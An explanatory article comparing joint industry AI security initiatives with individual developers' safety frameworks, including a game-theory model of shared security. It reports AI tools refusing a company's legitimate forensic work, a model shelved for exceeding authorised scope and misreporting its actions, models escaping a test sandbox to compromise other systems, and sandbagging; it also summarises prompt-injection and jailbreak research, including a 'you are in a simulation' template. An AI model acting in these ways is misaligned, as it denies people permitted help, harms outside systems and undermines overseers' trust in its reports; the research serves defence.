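# Joint industry security initiatives for AI and individual company safety frameworks

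## What the two kinds of arrangement are

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have two ways of managing the dangers of their most capable models. One is the company safety framework, a document in which one developer says which capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The other is the joint security initiative, in which two or more companies share information, standards, tools or rules to make AI systems more secure or to protect other systems from attacks that use AI. Several developers have a framework and also take part in a joint initiative. Both mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

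Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started the practice of writing safety frameworks in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) describes the industry's safety efforts since then as resting on "self-authored and self-enforced" documents. Such a document usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to walk an untrained person through making a pathogen. A single company makes these commitments to the public rather than to any specific party, and it can change them without anyone else's approval.

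According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, developers used that freedom over the past year when they backslid on safety commitments and "allegedly reinterpreted" requirements they had set for themselves. ARI is an advocacy group that wants mandatory federal standards, so it has a reason to emphasize these lapses. Legislators have started to narrow the freedom. ARI (2026) reports that three US states had enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026, which gives each company at least one authority with legal powers to answer to.

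In a joint security initiative, several companies make commitments, mostly to one another, and changing them requires the consent of the other members or of a board that acts for them. The Coalition for Secure AI, for example, has a governing board and a technical steering committee. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large US developers support, spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what information members would share with each other, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. One member presumably cannot change that agreement alone, but sharing under it is voluntary, so a member that has second thoughts can share less.

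### Three meanings of "AI security"

People use the phrase "AI security" for three jobs that call for quite different work.

One job is protecting models from theft and manipulation. A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights, which lets others run the models themselves. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code, was investigating a break-in when the closed AI tools it tried blocked its forensic work, apparently because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM 5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines, used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion. The chip maker NVIDIA describes this case in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* as an argument for open models. The case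 also illustrates why developers of closed models guard their weights, since a thief could run a stolen model with just as little interference. Attackers can also manipulate a model without stealing it. For instance, slipping corrupted examples into its training data may change how it behaves.

Preventing misuse is a different task, because the model has not been stolen and the danger comes from what a user wants it to do. Developers train models to refuse some requests and run filters around the models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. Jailbreaks can also be seen as manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* groups them with data poisoning, as flaws in a model that an attacker can exploit, and lists "capabilities of concern", such as help with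 biological weapons or cyberattacks, separately. That grouping makes sense for engineers, who have to fix the flaw whatever the attacker's purpose. For comparing promises, it is simpler to count jailbreaks as misuse, because misuse is what the safeguards are meant to stop.

The last job is protecting other people's software from attacks made with AI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Attackers can also use a model with this ability to find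 flaws. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to suffer most, because skilled attackers used to consider them not worth the effort and automation reduces that effort.

Doing one of these jobs well does not necessarily advance the others. Perfect protection of Anthropic's weights would not have fixed the flaw in OpenBSD, and fixing it does not help prevent jailbreaks.

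Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes problems under all three headings. Developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models. The worry is outsiders who do it on an industrial scale against the terms of service. As Meserole explains, the "student" model picks up the abilities of the "teacher" but not its safeguards. The outsider thus gets much of what the weights would provide without having to steal them. The copy will help with things that the original would refuse, and if its makers release it openly, attackers of every kind can use it against other people's software. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members own the models that others distil and have a commercial as well as a security interest in stopping this, but distillation works the same way whatever anyone's motives.

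### Four types of joint initiative

Joint initiatives differ in what their members pool. Some pool information, which means they voluntarily exchange facts about threats, flaws or capabilities, usually before or apart from any particular incident. Information sharing is different from incident reporting, which means telling an authority about an event after it has happened, usually by a deadline. Many older industries share information through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), where companies in one sector exchange security information. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 serves a similar purpose for frontier AI.

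Other joint initiatives, such as the Coalition for Secure AI, produce common standards and tools that members, and often outsiders, can choose to adopt. When Google announced the coalition in July 2024, Google security executive Heather Adkins said "it's not an executive order, it's not a regulation", according to Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards*. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched two years later, builds and shares open tools for defending software and AI agents.

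In joint software repair, companies look for flaws in programs that many of them depend on and get those flaws fixed. This relies on coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public, so that the maker can fix it first. The main example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave other organisations access to Mythos Preview. For flaws that still had no fix at launch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without giving attackers the details.

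The remaining type is a body that makes rules for its members. The usual model is the self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that can punish members for breaking its rules, often under a government agency. One example is FINRA, which polices US brokerage firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a similar body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name and timetable come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays their account and adds that nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the body would have. Without such powers,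 it would be hard to tell apart from a group that writes common standards.

| Initiative | Date | Members | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023; sharing agreement March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Information sharing |
| Coalition for Secure AI | July 2024 | More than 40 organisations by February 2026, among them Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta | Common standards and tools |
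| Project Glasswing | April 2026; members move to another Anthropic programme from October 2026 | Anthropic and about 50 partners; about 150 more invited in June 2026 | Joint repair of software |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | More than 120 by August 2026, among them NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM | Common standards and tools, with some joint repair |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as planners; membership undecided | Body with rules for members |

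The size of an alliance is a poor guide to how much its members have agreed to do. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Launch AI Security Alliance* listed about three dozen companies when the Open Secure AI Alliance started on 27 July 2026. Eight days later it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Companies don't usually accept burdensome duties that quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI had more than 40 partner organisations after a year and a half, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). The Forum has six members, which exchange sensitive facts about their own models.

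The memberships also overlap a good deal. Amazon and Microsoft belong to all four of the initiatives that have started. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are missing from NVIDIA's roster for the Open Secure AI Alliance, and part of the reason may be a disagreement over access to models. NVIDIA argues that defenders need models and tools they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Anthropic took the opposite approach with Project Glasswing, holding a dangerous model back from general release and choosing who could use it. NVIDIA also joined Project Glasswing, so a company can evidently take part in both.

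### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

A framework that one company writes for itself and an alliance of 120 companies look hard to compare. Five questions make it possible.

1. Whom does it bind? The answer may be one developer, the companies that signed, or every company whose models pass some level of capability.
2. What does it cover? An arrangement may deal with the theft of models, with misuse, with other people's software, or with some mixture. It may apply before a model's release, after it, or both.
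3. What triggers action? In a company framework it is typically a test result that crosses a capability threshold. Elsewhere it may be a newly found flaw or a fixed date, or just a member's own judgement that the others ought to know something.
4. Who checks? The company may check itself, or leave it to fellow members, a paid auditor or a government agency.
5. What follows a breach? Possible answers run from bad publicity through expulsion to a fine.

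The last question does not apply to some arrangements, because they impose no requirements a company could breach. A company that withholds information under a voluntary sharing agreement breaks no rule, and neither does one that ignores an optional guideline.

### A programme that one company runs and many join

Project Glasswing is hard to classify as either a company or a joint arrangement. It met the definition above of a joint security initiative. Its launch partners, which included Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft, used a shared tool on software that much of the world relies on, and they were to share lessons with each other "to the extent they're able".

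However, the answers to most of the five questions about Project Glasswing involve Anthropic. Anthropic decided who got the model. When it opened the project to about 150 more organisations in June, each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also committed to provide up to $100 million in credits for using the model and to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. The partners had no evident say in changing these terms.

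In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the members would move into its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for models with fewer restrictions on cyber work. They would enter the tier for the riskiest work, such as authorised test attacks on power grids or interbank transfer systems. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, only organisations can apply for that tier, with up to 25 approved users each, and they must attest to background checks and phishing-resistant logins, among other controls. The US government helps review the applications. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

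That looks like one company's arrangement, however many others join, because each agreement is between Anthropic and a single applicant. It isn't a company safety framework either, because a framework is a developer's promise about its own conduct and most of the conditions here apply to customers. Glasswing itself, from April to October, is best counted as a joint initiative for the work the partners did and as a company programme for the way it was governed. How such programmes are governed matters for more than classification. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes such selective access as a new centre of power, since AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

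A project started by one company can later move to another organisation. NVIDIA first announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, and on 14 September 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that the alliance was joining it. In April, Anthropic had written that "an independent, third-party body" might be the ideal home for this kind of work in the medium term. As of October, however, Glasswing's members were moving into a programme that Anthropic runs.

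## What a company's own safety framework commits it to

The three best-known company safety frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming, but OpenAI's safety announcement of 1 September still referred readers to version 2.

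### From naming a risk to publishing the result

A developer starts by naming the dangers it will look for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A company can also drop a danger from its list. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 and now handles it through other policies. OpenAI also keeps a list of dangers it can't yet test for properly, such as "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

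The developer then sets a capability threshold for each danger. OpenAI uses two levels, High for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical for models that could open up new ones. Anthropic bases its weapons thresholds on whom a model might help. The lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

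The promises about testing have become looser. Anthropic's first policy specified some of the tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a duty to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests can miss new dangers and go out of date quickly. In the same update, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic's reason for the change, that rushing makes tests worse, is plausible, but few regulated companies can extend a deadline they have just missed.

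Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to test whether a threshold has been crossed. A model crosses this one if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate would mean fitting two such years into one, which would take something like an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress.

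On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to private data, had just examined the company's position as of July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. Because that result is so close to 2, whoever interprets the data has a lot of influence over whether the threshold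 is judged to have been met.

Crossing the threshold triggered plans for Anthropic to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, and have AI search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. The company must also publish its findings, subject to outside review. These plans are demanding, but Anthropic can keep developing models while it works on them.

Companies usually respond to a weapons threshold by putting safeguards around the model. Anthropic's current set, which it calls ASL-3, includes classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), restricted access to less guarded versions, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability.

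As the last step, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, about three months early.

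### Cyber capability and the protection of weights

The three companies differ most on cyberattacks, where OpenAI has the most detailed thresholds. A model has High cyber capability if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without step-by-step human direction.

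OpenAI first had to apply Critical, the highest level in its framework, in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra the same month. The 2025 framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models and required the company to halt further development until it had done so. OpenAI therefore had to work out the safeguards when it already had a model reaching that level. The monitoring it introduced adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin.

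Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has a cyber threshold, for models that would give attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm. Anthropic's policy has none, even though the company held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release over its ability to find software flaws. Anthropic instead restricts cyber work through its rules for customers, which it can change more easily. For example, *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends those rules to new ways of breaking widely used encryption.

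Two of the companies refer to a scale for protecting model weights from RAND, a US research institute, which grades security by the strength of the attackers it should stop. Level 2 should stop opportunistic professionals, and level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable state hackers. Anthropic thinks a model that could help create new biological weapons, or automate research, would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But it lists this among its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic itself promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3.

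Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes this as RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers, having previously excluded only those working for the most capable states. It argued that the main danger at that level was many people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument is reasonable for amateurs making weapons, but weaker for a model whose value to a rival or a government lies in its research ability.

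Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High level triggers security controls in all three categories. For AI self-improvement, it triggers only those controls, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary.

### Who decides and who can change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately and what to do about the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, usually find out afterwards. But both must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway.

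At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety case before wide release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The independent analysis of version 3.1 of the framework calls the new governance section "thin" and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

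Anthropic is the most explicit about amendments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the rules they themselves apply when deciding on a model. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
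| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version, with a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Introduces the Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | First version |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Reasoned arguments replace fixed tests; longer interval between tests |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Recommends a security level for each threshold |
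| March and May 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 | New weapons threshold; narrower protection against insiders |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | High and Critical levels; persuasion moves out; new clause on rivals' releases |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Complete rewrite; separates company plans from industry recommendations |
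| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Higher security for misuse risks; adds a section on governance |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Trust can request outside reviews; revised thresholds for new weapons and automated research |

Not all of these changes weakened the promises, since one gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. But Anthropic published five versions of its framework in the first seven months of 2026, so anyone relying on a particular commitment has to check that it is still in the current version.

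### When a rival is less careful

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar one. Frameworks therefore often include a clause about competitors, and these clauses have become more important since 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its model would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that the policy always had such language, although readers could easily think the company had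 bound itself without exceptions.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

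Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite made the former exception to its pause commitment the default. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Now it promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to. Given what the company told investors in November, these conditions may soon matter in practice.

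Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. If that is right, an unconditional promise to pause could make the world less safe.

Each company judges its rivals for itself, usually from the outside. Anthropic concedes that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. If every developer has an exception for careless rivals, a single careless release can lead all of them to lower their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its own safeguards could fall, but the rival's could be very weak.

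Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model that merely matched what others already offered could stay below it. Google DeepMind's framework contains a milder version of the same idea. According to ConductAtlas' summary, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too.

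### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish its own safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

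The signatories did not agree on common thresholds or tests, or appoint anyone to compare the results. The commitments require each signatory to write a framework but leave most of the five questions for the company to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and Google DeepMind published its first one four days before the commitments came out. The deadline probably had more effect on the other signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published frameworks, so the commitments were fairly productive even though some signatories didn't keep them. Laws in several places now also require such frameworks.

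The Seoul text makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless, so as written it is stricter than Anthropic's current policy or OpenAI's. But each company defines for itself which risks are intolerable, so it would be hard to prove that any of them had broken its commitment.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test of what one company can do. The model was due in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

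Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately. A model that does more than its user allowed and then misreports it is a security problem even if no attacker is involved.

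Neither evaluation matches a capability threshold, because OpenAI's three categories measure what a model can do, while these tests measured what it tends to do. The decision fits the framework's purpose, since the framework calls for some safeguards against misbehaviour by very capable models. But the public accounts describe OpenAI applying its own standard for release, and no published threshold obviously required the result. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into rules.

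The case shows that a single company can act quickly. OpenAI disliked its test results and cancelled a major product that it had a commercial reason to release, without waiting for a law or for its competitors to agree. But the shelving was limited. GPT-6 Astra, which had a Critical cyber rating, was already on the market. OpenAI also planned to use the shelved model's base model for further research, according to Davis's (2026) summary of The Wall Street Journal's report, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

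Anthropic acted alone at an earlier stage. In November it postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic's shares rose on the news, reports Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That suggests a company can delay briefly without losing investors' confidence, but it is little evidence about a long delay during which competitors pull ahead. Amodei doesn't think voluntary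 steps are enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he presents them as first steps towards legislation that would also cover other developers.

### What a framework cannot reach

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra did not change the models of Google, Anthropic or any other company. A company's safeguards against misuse also apply only to its own models. An attacker stopped by one company's filters can try another company's model, or download one with published weights and run it without filters. The first company can close the attacker's account, but its framework gives it no control over what the attacker does next.

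A framework does not protect other organisations' computers either. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models were running with reduced safeguards in an internal test of their cyber abilities, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The harm happened during testing, so a decision about release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards that begin in the research phase. OpenAI can improve its own containment, but it can't strengthen the defences of every company that an escaped agent might reach. It now wants governments to impose security requirements on developers, the services that host models, and the businesses and people who use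 them.

A company's safety framework has even less control over flaws in shared software. The FFmpeg bug that Mythos Preview found was older than any developer's safety framework. Withholding a model keeps attackers from using it to find such a bug, but the bug remains, and another model could still find it. Fixing it is up to the software's maintainers, who are not party to any AI company's framework.

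## The argument that companies cannot secure AI alone

The case for joint action starts where company frameworks stop, with harm that crosses from one company to another. It has three premises:

1. One developer's weak security harms others.
2. A developer deciding alone undercounts that harm and so protects too little.
3. A joint arrangement can correct this at acceptable cost.

The argument requires all of these premises to be true. For example, even if a developer badly underestimated the harm it does to others, an alliance could still cost more than it saved.

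### How one developer's weakness reaches others

The clearest example is the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's containment failed and another company suffered the intrusion. Attackers can also use a model stolen from one company to attack others, or try a technique that got past one company's safeguards on another's.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and files that the agents read. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user attempts, this kind of attack comes from an outsider. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

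The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. But none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a weakly defended model with published weights, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, in which the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked on nine models with small changes. These figures may overstate how well attacks transfer between models, because participants could adapt what had worked on one model to the next. The sample of 44 attacks is also small.

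Ordinary jailbreaks transfer between models less predictably. *SoK* (2026), a survey, tested 13 attack methods on mostly older or smaller models and found average transfer rates from about 4% to 43%. Three of the methods worked better on the models they were transferred to than on the ones they were written for, probably because the former had weaker safeguards.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models to see how much a shared origin matters. They counted a jailbreak as reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. A jailbreak that was reliable on one model was also reliable 75% of the time on a second model built on the same base. The figure was 61% for a model from a fresh training run on the same data and 59% for one trained on different data. Frontier models are far larger and may behave differently.

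This evidence only partly supports the first premise. In the competition, attacks transferred well from strong models to weak ones but poorly in the other direction, so one developer's poor safeguards gave attackers little help against a careful rival. A developer with weak safeguards is at greater risk, because an attacker who has beaten a better-defended model can probably beat its model too. This is a good reason to warn others about attacks, but stolen weights and escaped agents are better evidence that careless developers endanger careful ones.

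A sceptic can also argue that one company's lapse matters little if attackers can get the same help from a model anyone can download. This is a good objection for abilities that many models have, but not for those of the most capable models, which downloadable models may not match.

### Why a company may protect too little

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) gives the standard account of why companies underinvest in shared security. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but at the time almost no airline screened bags that arrived from other carriers. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 began its journey in Malta and changed planes twice without anyone inspecting it. Screening therefore protects an airline less when its partners don't screen.

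The same reasoning applies to two AI developers, A and B. Each could suffer a loss (L) of 100. An unprotected developer has a 0.2 chance (p) of causing its own loss and a 0.4 chance (q) of passing a loss on to its partner. Protection costs 15 (c) and removes only the developer's risk of causing its own loss. Each developer can suffer the loss only once, so a second failure does not increase it. The expected costs are as follows.

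| | B protects | B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A protects** | A 15, B 15 | A 55, B 20 |
| **A does not** | A 20, B 55 | A 52, B 52 |

A developer that protects itself alone pays 15 and still faces an expected loss of 40 from its partner, for a total of 55. If neither protects itself, each expects to lose 20 through its own failure and 32 through its partner's, for a total of 52. The partner's failure adds 32 rather than 40 because it matters only in the 80% of cases where the developer hasn't already suffered the loss.

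If B protects, A is better off protecting too, because it pays 15 instead of 20. If B does not, A is better off saving its money, because it pays 52 instead of 55. B faces the same choice. It is therefore stable for both to protect or for neither to, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. The two can keep paying 52 each when they could pay 15, even if neither makes a mistake.

This happens whenever p(1 − q)L < c < pL, which here means a cost between 12 and 20. The upper limit is what protection saves a developer whose partner is also protected. The lower limit is what it saves when the partner is unprotected. It is smaller because in 40% of cases the partner would have caused the loss anyway. Outside that range the problem changes:

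| Cost of protection | What each developer does | What would get both to protect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 12 | Protects whatever the other does | Nothing further |
| 12 to 20 | Protects if it expects the other to | Confidence in the other, or a small fine |
| 20 to 52 | Stays unprotected whatever the other does, though both would gain if both protected | A rule with a penalty |
| Above 52 | Stays unprotected | A rule to protect outsiders, since the developers themselves would lose by it |

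The undercounting is clearest when protection costs 30. If B is protected, A's protection would save A 20 and B 40, but A counts only its own 20 and declines. A promise would not help much, because each developer would gain by breaking it. At a cost of 15, each wants to keep the promise as long as the other does. A fine of just over 3 for going unprotected would rule out the bad outcome at a cost of 15, but at 30 the fine would have to be just over 18. This is part of the case for an industry body that can punish its members.

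Adding developers can weaken each one's incentive to pay for protection. Kunreuther and Heal contrast a bomb, which destroys one plane, with a computer virus, which can infect every machine on a network. Jailbreaks and stolen weights are more like the virus, because copying them costs almost nothing. With six developers and the same numbers, a developer that protects itself still has a 92% chance of a loss from at least one of its five unprotected partners (1 − 0.6⁵). It would therefore pay for protection only if the protection cost less than about 1.6, rather than 12. If the failures behaved like bombs, the limit would be about 13.

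### How well the model fits AI developers

The assumption that a second disaster adds little to the first is reasonable for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, but not for everyday jailbreaks, whose harms add up. Developers also can't inspect each other's defences, much as airlines couldn't inspect each other's bags.

Other assumptions in the model also fit AI companies badly. Its firms are identical, know all the probabilities, and have perfect protection against risks that originate inside the firm. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the least robust AI model as against the most robust one, and no model resisted every attack. Differences between companies could help, however. In *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, Heal and Kunreuther describe the smallest group of firms whose decision to protect themselves would lead all the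 others to do the same. If such a group exists in AI, an alliance needn't include every company, but it will not persuade a company for which protection costs more than it saves even when everyone else is protected.

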